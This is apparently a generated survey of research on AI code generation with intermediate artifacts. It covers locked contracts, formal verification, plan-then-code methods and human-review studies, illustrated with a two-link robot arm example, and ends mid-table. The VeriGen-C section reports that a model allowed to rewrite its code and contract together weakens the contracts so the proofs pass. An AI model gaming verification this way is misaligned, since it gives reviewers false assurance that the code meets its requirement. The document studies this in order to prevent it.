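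After a change like this, the model should regenerate everything that depends on the derivation, and people or tools should repeat the checks. The traceability table shows which functions and tests to include. Even code that looks the same must be compared again, because its meaning may have changed along with the definition.

Corrections should also start with the approved artifact. If a programmer fixes a formula only in the code, the next round of generation may bring the old formula back. One way to prevent this is to store a hash, a short value calculated from the artifact's contents, with each approval. If the contents change, so does the hash, and the build system can block code based on the old version until someone approves the new one.

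### Locked contracts and proofs

A workflow by Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, includes this kind of lock. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program satisfies its contract for every permitted input. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to write and verify published algorithms in ten steps:

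| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The model turns the published description into pseudocode, points out ambiguities and writes a contract. A person reviews all of this and approves it, which locks the contract |
| 3–4 | Conversion tools produce Python and Dafny programs from the pseudocode and contract. Random tests of the Python program check whether it satisfies the contract |
| 5–6 | The model proposes facts that should remain true each time a loop repeats. A program looks for counterexamples, and the model plans the proof |
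| 7–9 | The model writes the proof, verifies it in pieces, then makes the complete file pass |
| 10 | The system saves a record of the work for later projects |

In the third step, the language model runs a tool that converts the approved pseudocode into code. This leaves less room for the code to depart from the pseudocode than if the model wrote the program from scratch. The conversion can still introduce errors, and the researchers rely on testing and verification to find them.

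The lock covers the contract and every definition it uses, because changing a definition can change what the contract permits. For the arm, a contract for `Solver.solve` might require every returned pose to "reach" the target, with "reach" defined separately to allow an error of one millimetre. If the model changed that definition to one metre, the contract's text would stay the same but would permit useless answers. Under the Dafny workflow, the lock would detect the change, and the system would accept it only after the user confirmed it.

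Other checks prevent the model from making the proof easier by changing the program. The model can add code only if that code serves the proof and has no effect when the program runs. It also can't add unproved assumptions, because a verifier will accept a proof that depends on a false one.

Wesselink and colleagues verified 37 algorithms, mostly from graph theory. The largest verification file had 9,731 lines, and the time from the first specification to a successful proof ranged from 1 to 123 calendar days, including long periods when work stalled. The algorithms were well known, so the models may have seen them during training. The study had no controlled comparison with proofs developed by people. It also doesn't show how well the workflow would handle robot code, which often involves trigonometry and rounding errors.

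The proof is only as useful as the contract. Wesselink and colleagues warn that the human reviewer may overlook an error or omission in it, which could undermine the whole verification. In one of their most autonomous examples, Edmonds' blossom algorithm, the model developed the contracts, and the person only chose the problem and monitored progress. For an engineering project, the expert's time would be better spent reviewing the contract carefully than reading thousands of lines of proof.

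### Proofs of contracts that require too little

If the contract isn't fixed, a model can make a proof succeed by weakening what the contract requires of the program. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From Natural Language to Verified C* using VeriGen-C, a system that writes C programs with formal contracts. A verifier checks each program against its contract. If the proof succeeds, a second check compares the contract with the original requirement. A language model matches individual clauses, and fixed rules determine whether to accept the contract.

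The study compared a single request with several versions of a staged process, all using GPT-5.4. In the staged process, the model wrote the code, then the facts about its loops, then the function's contract, and tried to repair failed proofs. In the guided versions, the model also received rules for writing code and contracts that the verifier could handle, such as using named counters and simple loops. The first number in each cell counts the programs proved, and the second counts those that also passed the check against the requirement.

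| Method | HumanEval-X (164 tasks) | FM-Bench (70 tasks) | LiveCodeBench Lite (201 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 13 / 9 | 31 / 31 | 21 / 13 |
| Stages without guidance | 37 / 22 | 42 / 31 | 104 / 50 |
| Stages with guidance | 95 / 73 | 61 / 56 | 142 / 118 |
| Stages with guidance, but code and contract rewritten together after each failure | 80 / 39 | 58 / 9 | 128 / 54 |

On FM-Bench, unguided stages increased the number of proofs from 31 to 42, but the number that also met the requirement stayed at 31. Eight of the 42 contracts covered only basic properties, such as safe memory access and the range of the output. With guidance, 56 programs passed both checks. Unguided staged runs used about eight model calls per task, compared with about six with guidance and one without stages. On the other two sets of tasks, stages helped even without guidance.

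A contract for the arm could be just as weak, requiring only that `hand_position` return two numbers between −2 and 2 without accessing memory it shouldn't. The faulty function satisfies that contract for every pair of angles, so a verifier could prove it correct even though it puts the hand in the wrong place.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when the model rewrites the code and contract together after every failure. On FM-Bench, the verifier accepted 58 programs, but only nine also met the requirement. The full VeriGen-C process first tries to repair the contract and the facts about the loops without changing the code, and changes the code as well only if those attempts fail. This works much better, but it still lets the model revise the contract. Once an expert has approved the contract, it would be safer to lock it and allow changes only to the code and the supporting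 proof.

The requirement check was also lenient. It could accept a contract that covered only one branch of the required behaviour, so "met the requirement" doesn't mean the contract covered all of it. An auditor examined 298 proved programs and agreed with the check's decision to accept or reject in 290 cases. This supports the comparison between methods, though one person did the whole audit.

*BRIDGE* (George, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) links code, a specification, and theorems with attempted proofs, all in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The researchers tested specifications more directly by checking whether each one accepted correct programs and rejected wrong ones. An engineer could do the same for the arm by giving the contract the wrong version of `hand_position`, with cos(b). If the contract accepts that version, it needs more work.

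To enforce an expert's decision, the specification has to come from the approved equations. George and colleagues often had the model write the code first, because models handled executable programs more reliably than full specifications. But if a model bases its specification on the faulty arm code, it may state that x should equal cos a + cos b. The code will then match the specification, and the proof will be valid even though the code is wrong.

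In the main experiment, the most successful version of BRIDGE had the model sketch a solution in the style of a functional language such as OCaml or Haskell before writing it in Lean. The model solved 59 of 178 problems this way, compared with 44 when asked directly and 49 when it wrote an extra Lean-style step of similar length. With three rounds of repair, the totals were 83, 77 and 81. A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted the program and the program passed the tests, even without a proof that it met its specification.

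These results suggest that the form of the intermediate step matters, but they don't show how many mismatches the checks between artifacts prevented. The researchers warn that generated specifications can be weak or too closely based on the code and that their checks don't eliminate false confidence.

### Reading properties back from a simulation

In engineering simulations, an agent can follow a plan incorrectly without producing an error message. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by inspecting the model the agent has built. The system uses Abaqus, a program that calculates quantities such as stress and vibration by dividing an object into small elements. An engineer first approves a plan in which each step has an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result.

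The agent carries out each step on a temporary copy of the simulation model, then reads back properties such as the type and number of elements. It also produces images to check the shape of the part or the direction of a load. If the results match the approved step, the system saves the changes, and the next step starts from the saved model. If they don't, the agent tries again.

The plan for a bracket might require a downward force of 500 newtons on the outer edge, but the agent's script could apply the right force to the inner edge. A reviewer reading only the script might not know which edge a label such as `Edge-4` refers to. An image of the finished model would show the force in the wrong place.

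Lei and colleagues ran the system three times on each of six benchmark problems. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the published reference. The agent made 134 attempts at repair, and 117 of these dealt with faults that the system had found before saving the step. The other 17 attempts dealt with eight faults that had passed their own step's checks:

- Four came from work that departed from the approved plan.
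- Two came from details missing from the plan.
- Two came from conflicts between steps that were each correct on their own.

In the four cases where the agent departed from the plan, its verification was not strict enough. The same checks found the fault in other runs of the same problem. This inconsistency is a reason to define the checks in advance, for example with a script that always compares the element type and the position of each load with the approved values.

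When the system found a fault in an earlier step, the agent corrected the affected part, rebuilt the later steps that depended on it and checked them against their last verified settings. Seven of the eight repairs succeeded. The eighth involved a mismatch of units between steps that became apparent only when the agent extracted the results. By then, nearly the whole simulation depended on the mistake. Trying to repair it damaged the model, and the run ended without an answer.

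The other failed run produced a stress of roughly the right size but with the wrong sign, because the sign flipped when the agent extracted the result. The error passed every automatic check and the engineer's review. The sign usually distinguishes tension from compression, so if the approved plan had stated which one to expect, a simple comparison could have caught the error.

An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer in this study. The system it reviewed used the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewing agent didn't have the reference answers. It approved the work at about 80% of 134 review points, and all 27 of its corrections concerned engineering decisions, such as the direction of a load. Lei and colleagues say they still need to test the process with practising engineers. Their results show that reading properties back can expose many departures from a plan, but they don't show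 how many of these a human reviewer would notice.

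## Whether splitting the task produces better code

Checking one program against an approved derivation doesn't show whether splitting the task made the model more likely to write correct code. Most direct comparisons favour splitting over single-prompt generation, some by a wide margin. However, few used the same amount of computation for both methods, and on short problems the gain is often small or negative.

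### Making a fair comparison

The usual score, pass@1, counts only a model's first program for each problem. But a model can write a different program each time it gets the same request, so researchers often generate several. If c out of n programs pass, pass@1 for that problem is c/n. A related score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

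Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If three out of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 30%, but pass@5 is 92%. A method that makes five attempts and keeps the best will therefore look far better than a single attempt by the same model. Keeping the best also requires tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, and an engineer with a new mechanism may not have such tests.

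A fair comparison gives both methods the same model, number of attempts and feedback from running the code. It also gives them the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's input and output. Otherwise, a model that writes a plan might do better only because it wrote more before answering. George and colleagues included the extra Lean-style step in BRIDGE to control for this.

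### Plans before code

*MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2026) tested a method called Modularization-of-Thought. The model first writes a three-level plan covering the main steps, how to carry out each one, and details such as loops and boundary cases. Each entry states its purpose, the reason for the choice and how to implement it. The model then writes code from this plan, which nobody checks, and creates a separate function only where one is useful.

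In one example, the task is to find the largest sum among several lists of numbers, divided by K. The plan has three main steps, including "Compute the sum of each sublist", and ten entries below them. One of the most detailed is "Use a for loop to iterate over sublist".

The evaluation covers MoT and six other methods on eight benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Six of the benchmarks come from two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, each with three versions of the tests. The others are LiveCodeBench, with 1,055 problems from programming contests, and RAL-Bench, which asks for a complete software project. The table compares MoT with a single request that contains only the problem. All scores are pass@1 except those for RAL-Bench, which are the average share of tests passed.

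| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, one request | GPT-4o-mini, MoT | DeepSeek-R1, one request | DeepSeek-R1, MoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| HumanEval+ | 81.1% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| MBPP | 59.9% | 73.9% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| MBPP+ | 47.9% | 58.1% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 38.3% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| RAL-Bench | 12.2% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 46.2% |

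MoT had the highest score on every benchmark with both models. Pan and Zhang report average improvements over the other methods of 0.03% to 32.85%. That range is so wide that the results for each benchmark and rival method are more informative than an overall figure. HumanEval has 164 problems, so DeepSeek-R1's gain is about three problems there and one on HumanEval+.

Writing a plan first did not always produce better code. In the Self-Planning method, the model lists the steps and then writes the code. With GPT-4o-mini, this scored lower than the single request on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 21.9% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the single request. It scored higher than the single request on RAL-Bench, at 15.4%, which suggests that plans help more with larger programs.

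MoT also used more tokens, averaging 784 per HumanEval problem with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 477 for the single request. The increase came from longer prompts. The model's output was shorter, at 282 tokens instead of 358, so the gain doesn't seem to come from writing more. That is surprisingly little text for a three-level plan and a program, though Pan and Zhang explain that the entries are brief and simple steps need less detail. They give no token counts for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

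Earlier methods used more tokens. In CodeChain (2023), the model writes modular programs and revises them using representative functions from its own attempts. When Pan and Zhang reproduced it with GPT-4o-mini, it solved 90.9% of HumanEval problems and used 4,323 tokens per problem. That was 2.5 percentage points more than a single request solved, but it took about nine times as many tokens, enough for nine separate attempts at each problem.

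### Gains from training and gains from prompting

A plan can also be a series of standard engineering documents. In *Lifecycle-Aware code generation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models turn a short request into detailed requirements, then a state machine, then pseudocode and finally Python. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. One of their examples is an alarm that sounds when an aircraft approaches, reaches or leaves its assigned altitude.

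The framework's reported improvement in correctness of up to 75% measures the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. The researchers fine-tuned small models on complete chains of these documents, many of them based on an aviation standard. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's CodeBLEU score then rose from 0.170 to 0.297. The model worked in stages both before and after fine-tuning, so the increase doesn't show what the stages contributed.

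A separate comparison tested whether generating code in stages works better than a single request. Without fine-tuning, generating code in stages raised the CodeBLEU score for five of eight models and lowered it for three. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.267 to 0.309, but GPT-3.5 fell from 0.221 to 0.137. All eight models did better on exact match with a single request. Xing and colleagues then trained separate copies of four small models for each method. In this fairer test, the staged versions scored 15–23% higher on CodeBLEU.

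The headline comparisons with commercial models combine the effects of splitting the task and fine-tuning. The fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 11.2% higher than DeepSeek-R1, but only because DeepSeek-R1 had to answer in one step. Without any extra training, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the small model when it also worked in stages.

None of these scores shows whether the programs work. CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference program in its wording, structure and data flow. The faulty version of `hand_position` would probably score well because nearly all of it matches the correct one. GPT-4o also wrote some of the reference programs from pseudocode. Going through pseudocode may therefore make a program look more like the reference without making it more correct.

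### Splitting and debugging engineering code

The robot experiments in *ModuLoop* show larger gains, and they separate the effect of splitting from that of debugging. GPT-4o had to write a program that locates a depth camera relative to a robot arm, so that the arm can reach objects in the camera's view. The camera stood 1.3 m from the arm, and the program had to bring the error below 2 cm. The researchers ran each method 30 times.

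| Method | Programs without code errors | Programs judged accurate enough |
|---|---|---|
| One request | None recorded | None recorded |
| One request, with debugging | 3 | None recorded |
| Separate modules | 7 | 2 |
| Separate modules, with debugging | 29 | 26 |

In the versions with debugging, the model could add messages to a failed program to find the cause, then correct it, up to ten times. Debugging rarely fixed a program written from a single request, and splitting the task without debugging rarely produced an accurate one. The fairest comparison is between the two versions with debugging, because both had the same feedback and limit on attempts. In that comparison, splitting raised the number of error-free programs from 3 to 29. But the modular version also made a separate request for each part, and the paper doesn't report how many tokens either version used.

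The accuracy figures need some caution because the 26 runs judged successful had an average error of 4.8 cm, measured on the robot, so at least one must have missed the 2 cm limit. The median was 1.1 cm, which suggests that most met it.

Ready-made functions were nearly as effective at preventing code errors. When GPT-4o was given a library that included calibration functions, as in *Code as Policies*, it wrote error-free programs in 27 of 30 runs without debugging. Their average error was 3.8 cm, and none is recorded as succeeding on accuracy.

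The researchers also tested five tasks in which the arm picked up and moved objects, running each method 25 times per task. On average, programs from a single request succeeded in 39% of runs, and programs written in modules succeeded in 70%. Splitting helped most when the robot had to pick up sweets in order from farthest to nearest, raising successes from 3 to 19 out of 25. Debugging brought the overall average to 87%, although the model only checked its code against a list of likely faults, because trial runs risked collisions.

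Newer models have also failed to write a complete simulation in one piece. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a description of a system of pumps, pipes and valves in a neutral format and had to write a small function, called a wrapper, that translated each type of component into simulation code. The two targets were WNTR, a Python library for water networks, and Modelica, a modelling language.

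In an additional test, none of the models produced valid code when asked for the complete Modelica file for one network. With separate wrappers, Kimi K2.5's functions ran successfully in up to 87% of cases.

This result is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks, because the two tasks had different standards. A wrapper passed if it ran on dummy input, while the complete file had to be valid Modelica. Stürmer and colleagues call the wrapper score pass@1, but it doesn't measure whether the code is correct. When they compared the Modelica simulations with reference results, no component matched, even after a coding agent had revised the code until it ran. The additional test covered only one network, and they don't report how many attempts each model had.

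The WNTR results show a similar gap between code that runs and code that is right. With an agent that could revise its work, 94% of Kimi K2.5's wrappers ran, but on average only 37.5% of components behaved like those in the reference simulation. The WNTR tests did not include complete files. Splitting the work into wrappers may have made the code easier to run, but it didn't prevent errors such as choosing the wrong type of valve or converting a unit incorrectly.

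Models also wrote better wrappers when the prompt included about 6,000 words of selected WNTR code than when it included all 85,000 words of the library. An engineer who splits a task can likewise include only the code relevant to each request.

### Whether the code itself has to be modular

Splitting a task usually produces code with more functions, so readers could easily credit the functions for any improvement. *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation* (Kang, Seo and Kim, 2024) tested whether models write better programs when the examples in the prompt are modular.

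To measure modularity, they counted the independent paths through a program, which increase with every branch and loop, and allowed five paths per function. A program with 20 paths should therefore have four functions, and it scores 0.5 if it has only two. The highest possible score is 1.

The main comparison started with contest solutions written as a single block, which GPT-3.5 rewrote as several functions. People then made a second version by hand, replacing each function call in the rewrite with the code inside that function. The two versions of each example should therefore differ only in whether they contain functions. Each model saw two examples of one kind and then attempted new problems. The table gives pass@1 on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems.

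| Model | Modular examples | Same examples with functions folded back in |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 2.57% | 4.35% |
| Code Llama 34B | 3.39% | 5.61% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 8.02% | 8.19% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 9.38% | 8.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.29% | 14.40% |

The folded versions did slightly or clearly better with four of the five models. On another collection, APPS, the modular examples were ahead by at most about one percentage point. Kang and colleagues also tested 100 examples one at a time and compared each one's modularity with the resulting pass@1. The correlation was weak and negative, at −0.34 for Code Llama 7B and −0.21 for DeepSeekCoder 6.7B. Fine-tuning on modular programs gave lower scores than fine-tuning on single-block programs.

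GPT-3.5's rewriting seemed to help for some reason other than modularity. On APPS, DeepSeekCoder solved 10.7% of problems after seeing the original single-block programs and 12.6% after seeing the folded versions, although neither kind was modular. Kang and colleagues suspect that an earlier study, which attributed such gains to modularity, measured side effects of the rewriting.

These models are now old, and the experiment concerned the style of examples and training data. The models still wrote each program in response to a single request, so the results don't contradict those of MoT or ModuLoop, where the model worked through its own task in stages. But they make it less likely that code improves simply because it contains more functions. An engineer has little reason to expect better results just because the program pasted into a prompt is well organised.

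Pan and Zhang tried to separate the effects of the plan and the modules by removing one at a time. When GPT-4o-mini kept the three-level plan but wrote the code in one step, its HumanEval score fell from 92.1% to 82.9%. When it kept the modules but worked without the plan, it scored 85.4%. Both scores are below the 88.4% it got with no special instructions.

DeepSeek-R1's results are even harder to explain. It scored 58.5% with the plan alone and 64.6% with the modules alone, compared with 93.3% for the plain request. Removing part of a useful method should at worst remove its benefit. A drop of about 30 points below the plain request suggests that the shortened prompts caused new problems, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributes.

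### Results with the same token budget

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting a problem with generating the whole program, using equal token budgets. In the splitting method, a model first divides the problem into functions and describes the inputs, outputs and purpose of each. A second copy of the model then writes several versions of each function without seeing the code for the other functions. A program combines the versions in different ways and tests the results.

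Splitting a problem into functions lets a model produce many candidate programs from few requests. If a problem has three functions and the model writes eight versions of each, 25 requests (one for the division and 24 for the functions) give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 complete programs. But the functions fit together only if their descriptions are precise. If a description leaves out an angle's unit, for example, only some of the combinations will work.

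Models don't split problems well without training. Llama 3.1 8B solved 14.5% of a set of contest problems when it split them in this way, compared with 26.6% when it used the same number of tokens to write whole programs. Decugis and colleagues call this loss a "format tax". They suggest that the models were trained on too little modular code, since only 65% of the solutions in one large training set contain any functions.

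They therefore trained models to divide problems and write the parts, rewarding them when the combined programs passed tests. The table compares the LiveCodeBench results of Qwen 2.5 7B trained this way with those of the same model trained in a standard way to write whole programs. A problem counts as solved if any of the programs generated within the budget is correct.

| Tokens per problem | Whole programs | Separate functions |
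|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

Splitting the task gave worse results at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens and better results from 50,000 tokens. Its lead shrinks to between one and three percentage points when compared with the best whole-program training method at each budget. Decugis and colleagues say they don't expect the method to improve pass@1, because the model writes each function without access to its code for the others. During training, the model also learned to use fewer functions, which moved it back towards writing whole programs.

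The table's low-budget results apply to an engineer who asks for one program or a few. The gains at high budgets depend on running up to 4,096 combinations for each way of dividing the problem, and on tests that can identify a correct one. If the tests are weak, trying more candidates also makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass, such as a version of `solve_trig_eq` that misses the solution at 180°.

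Too much splitting can also cause problems in a simple prompt. When Pan and Zhang varied the number of levels in the plan, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.5% on HumanEval with one level, 85.4% with two, 92.1% with three and 87.2% with four. Only the three-level plan beat the plain request, and they recommend that depth partly because of its results on these same problems. On RAL-Bench, all four depths scored between 22% and 26%, compared with 12.2% for a single request. Almost any plan seems to help with a complete project, but too much planning can easily make a function of a few lines worse.

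### Models that reason before they answer

A model that reasons at length may plan a program's parts without being asked, in which case asking for a plan would help less. Pan and Zhang's results partly support this. On seven of the eight benchmarks, MoT's gain over the single request was smaller with DeepSeek-R1 than with GPT-4o-mini. On MBPP, the gain was 14 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 5.5 with DeepSeek-R1.

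On LiveCodeBench it barely changed, but most of DeepSeek-R1's improvement there didn't need MoT's three-level plan. A prompt to work step by step raised its score from 64.8% to 74.2%, and MoT added only about one more point. RAL-Bench was the exception, with gains of 30 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.6 for GPT-4o-mini. However, two examples in the prompt were enough to raise DeepSeek-R1's score from 16.2% to 37.3%, so much of its gain may have come from clearer guidance on what to produce.

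Extra instructions can also make a reasoning model worse. On HumanEval, every method except MoT lowered DeepSeek-R1's score. The largest drop, from 93.3% to 66.5%, came from a method in which the model writes its own tests and revises its code.

Pan and Zhang also ran MoT with GPT-5 on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark of complete software projects at three levels of difficulty. The average share of tests passed rose from 20.7% to 36.8% on medium projects and from 9.6% to 20.7% on hard ones, but fell from 38.4% to 34.8% on easy ones. On RAL-Bench, GPT-5 improved from 38.5% to 46.2%, a smaller gain than either older model had. Pan and Zhang give no token counts for these runs. Splitting the task into stages also helped GPT-5.4 in VeriGen-C, though that study counted proofs rather than programs that passed tests. Splitting the task can therefore still help newer models with demanding work, even if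 it adds little on short problems.

These tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 used general software. For engineering code, ModuLoop's large gains were with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Stürmer and colleagues tried complete files for only one network. Gerstmayr and colleagues tested the effect of extended reasoning on mechanical simulations but didn't compare one request with several. None of these experiments shows how much splitting a task helps a recent reasoning model write correct engineering code.

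## Whether intermediate steps help people find errors

Intermediate artifacts that don't improve the code could still be worth asking for if they help people catch mistakes. Automatic test scores like DecompRL's don't measure this, and most of the experiments with people are small. Those experiments show most clearly that people feel more in control when they can see and edit the steps, but it is much less certain whether people find more errors.

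### What a study would have to measure

Suppose engineers review 20 versions of the program for the two-link arm. Ten are correct, and ten have a fault such as b in place of a + b. A study could record four outcomes:

| Outcome | Measurement for the arm programs |
|---|---|
| Errors found | How many of the ten faulty programs the engineers reject for the right reason |
| Correct work rejected | How many of the ten correct programs they also reject |
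| Time | Minutes spent on each program |
| Confidence | How sure they say they are of each decision |

A study of whether intermediate steps help people find errors needs to count the correct programs reviewers reject as well as the faults they catch, because someone who rejects every program will catch every fault. It also needs to record review time, since people who review for twice as long will probably find more errors with or without the steps. Reviewers' confidence is informative only alongside their accuracy, because it may rise either because they have found the faults or because a tidy set of steps has reassured them.

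### Reviewing data analysis step by step

The closest thing to a direct test comes from data analysis. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. The replies contained 24 lines of code on average, and people often lost track of the model's assumptions. They corrected an assumption in 36 of their 301 prompts.

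The researchers then built two tools that showed these assumptions and let the user edit them. In Stepwise, the model listed its assumptions for one step, then wrote and ran the code for that step before moving on to the next. In Phasewise, the user reviewed the assumptions for the whole task, then the full plan, then the code. A third tool, which worked like an ordinary chat, listed assumptions that users could not edit and immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task. All three used GPT-4 Turbo.

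Eighteen people who knew Python and regularly analysed data did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had altered the tasks so that the model would fail without help, and it failed in all ten trial runs of each task on each tool. One task asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products. The model overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and did not clean the ratings column. Each task had two such faults, and participants had 15 minutes to correct both. If they said they had finished before correcting both, the researcher gave them a hint.

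| Tool | Times someone declared a task finished with a fault remaining | Tasks never completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 1 | About 9 minutes |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 | About 11 minutes |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 | About 10 minutes |

Participants did 36 tasks with each tool. The differences in premature finishes and time were not statistically significant, and there were too few uncompleted tasks to compare. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If the true rates of premature finishes were 36% with chat and 22% with Stepwise, a standard calculation suggests that a study would need about 160 tasks per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

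The questionnaire results were clearer. Participants felt significantly more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise, and they found it easier to step in when the model went wrong. They also rated checking as easier, though this difference was only just significant. They felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with chat. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that the questionnaires measured perceived control and that future work should measure actual control.

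Splitting the task may be only part of the reason participants preferred Stepwise and Phasewise. Both tools also let people edit the code, ask about selected lines and run side queries on the data, none of which the chat tool allowed. Participants ran 82 side queries, about three quarters of them to understand the data.

One participant caught an error by reading the column statistics that Phasewise displayed. The task asked for popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the model had counted "Unknown" as a genre. The participant corrected this assumption before the model wrote any code. But another participant expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable, and a third said that checking still meant reading all the code. A mechanical engineer who can't read Python couldn't check it that way, and the study had no participants like that.

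The study also could not measure whether people reject correct work, one of the four outcomes, because every task started with faults and participants knew they were responsible for finding them.

Some people avoided correcting a mistake they had noticed. If they changed an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits. An engineer who has spent an hour fixing helper functions may be similarly reluctant to reopen the derivation.

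### An early study with programmers

*CoLadder* (Yen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a study from the year before, found a larger difference in correctness. It tested an editor in which programmers break a task into a tree of short prompts and can select a prompt to highlight the code it produced. Twelve experienced programmers did one task with the CoLadder editor and one with an editor that, like GitHub Copilot, suggested code based on comments. Both editors used GPT-4. The tasks involved machine learning or data visualisation, with a limit of 12 minutes and a small bonus for a correct solution.

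With CoLadder, six of the seven programmers who thought they had finished were right, compared with three of six with the other editor. The programmers took longer with CoLadder, an average of 11.7 minutes compared with 10.1, and did not become significantly more confident that the generated code was correct.

This is the opposite of what happened in the data analysis study, where people felt better about checking but their results didn't measurably improve. It's another reason to measure confidence and accuracy separately. But a difference of three people is weak evidence, and the paper reports no significance test for correctness. The programmers may also have ended up with better code because they planned more carefully, rather than because they were better at spotting the model's errors. Yen and colleagues wanted the tool to encourage planning and weren't surprised by the extra time.

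### Teachers who correct the science before the code

Teachers have much in common with the domain experts who review engineering code, because they can judge the science in a simulation without being able to judge the program. Kaputa, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SimStep*, built a tool that lets them correct four diagrams before a model writes an interactive simulation:

1. The concept graph shows the scientific quantities and how they are related.
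2. The scenario graph applies them to an example, such as a hot-air balloon.
3. The learning goal graph keeps only the parts that students need for a chosen goal.
4. The interaction graph adds the controls, such as a slider for temperature.

The paper explains the tool with the example of an imaginary teacher preparing a lesson on buoyancy. The model's concept graph links the buoyant force directly to the object's mass. The teacher deletes that link and adds the correct relationship, B = ρVg, where ρ is the density of the surrounding fluid, V is the volume displaced and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the wrong link, adding sandbags to a balloon's basket could change the buoyant force, when it should change only the weight. The balloon might still rise and fall convincingly on the screen.

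Eleven educators with an average of nine years' experience tried SimStep in individual sessions of about 90 minutes. After a demonstration, each made at least one simulation. On average, they rated the tool 4.7 out of 6 for usability and 5.1 for how easily they could see the parts of their work. The study had no comparison tool, and the researchers did not count the errors in the diagrams or how many the teachers corrected. The study is evidence that teachers can use SimStep's diagrams and like working with them, but not that the diagrams help them find mistakes.

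Participants found the diagrams easy at first, but correcting the finished simulation took more effort, and one struggled to describe the faults precisely enough for the model. Participants also paid less attention to the interaction graph once it appeared next to a working simulation. Engineers may likewise pay less attention to a derivation shown beside an animated robot arm.

In a separate test, a student of learning design rated how closely each diagram followed the previous one and the user's inputs, using 13 specifications. Concept graphs averaged 8.5 out of 10, but scenario graphs averaged only 6.7. A teacher who approves the concept graph therefore still has to check the next diagram, because the model can introduce mistakes when it applies the concepts to an example. The student said they may have scored more familiar topics more harshly. That could be bias, or the student may have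 found more faults in subjects they knew better.

### Verified facts in the code

*VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) instead adds checked statements to the code itself. GPT-5.1 writes a program in C along with assertions, which are conditions that should hold at particular points. For example, a list should be in order after a sorting function runs. Software called a bounded model checker then looks for a counterexample among all runs in which no loop repeats more than five times. If it finds none, the assertion appears in the program as a plain-English comment marked as a fact.

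The researchers tested these comments with ten multiple-choice questions about programs. Crowdworkers with jobs in information technology saw one program, with or without the comments, and had three minutes to answer one question. They completed 400 answers. With the comments, accuracy was higher on eight questions and the same on the other two, and people generally answered faster. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, but people took 96 seconds to answer instead of 82.

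But each question was about something in one of the facts, so the annotated programs contained the answer in different words. The experiment measured whether people could find and understand a true statement, and nobody had to look for a bug. The result is still useful because reviewers need to understand a program before they can judge it.

Assertions that fail may be more useful for finding bugs than those that pass, but VIVERRA shows only the verified ones. Showing failures would also produce false alarms. In one program, 14 of 23 assertions failed because the checker approximated some operations, not because the program was wrong. To test whether the extra warnings help more than they mislead, an experiment could count how often people reject correct work.

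Wu and colleagues warn that a partial set of facts may lead people to believe the whole program is correct. For example, "every pair of angles returned puts the hand at the target" would be true of an arm solver that misses the solution at 180°, but a hurried reviewer could take it as a sign that the solver is complete. The comments might also suggest a broader guarantee than the checker provides. It examines a version of the program in which the language model has shortened the loops, so a fact may not hold in the version the user receives.

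### How experience affects the result

In *Toward an End-to-End Pipeline from Requirements to Code*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hof (2025) built two AI agents for ParaPy and tested them with people from industry. ParaPy is a Python framework for knowledge-based engineering, in which engineers write design rules as code that generates a part's geometry. One agent writes and debugs code, and the other explains the framework. Nine participants worked both by hand and with the agents, for up to about 20 minutes each time.

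The thesis compared AI assistance with manual work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of intermediate artifacts. It's relevant because people with different levels of experience had to supervise code that the AI wrote faster than they could.

| Experience | Errors per feature, by hand | Errors per feature, with the agents | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2.00 | 0.89 | +9.0% |
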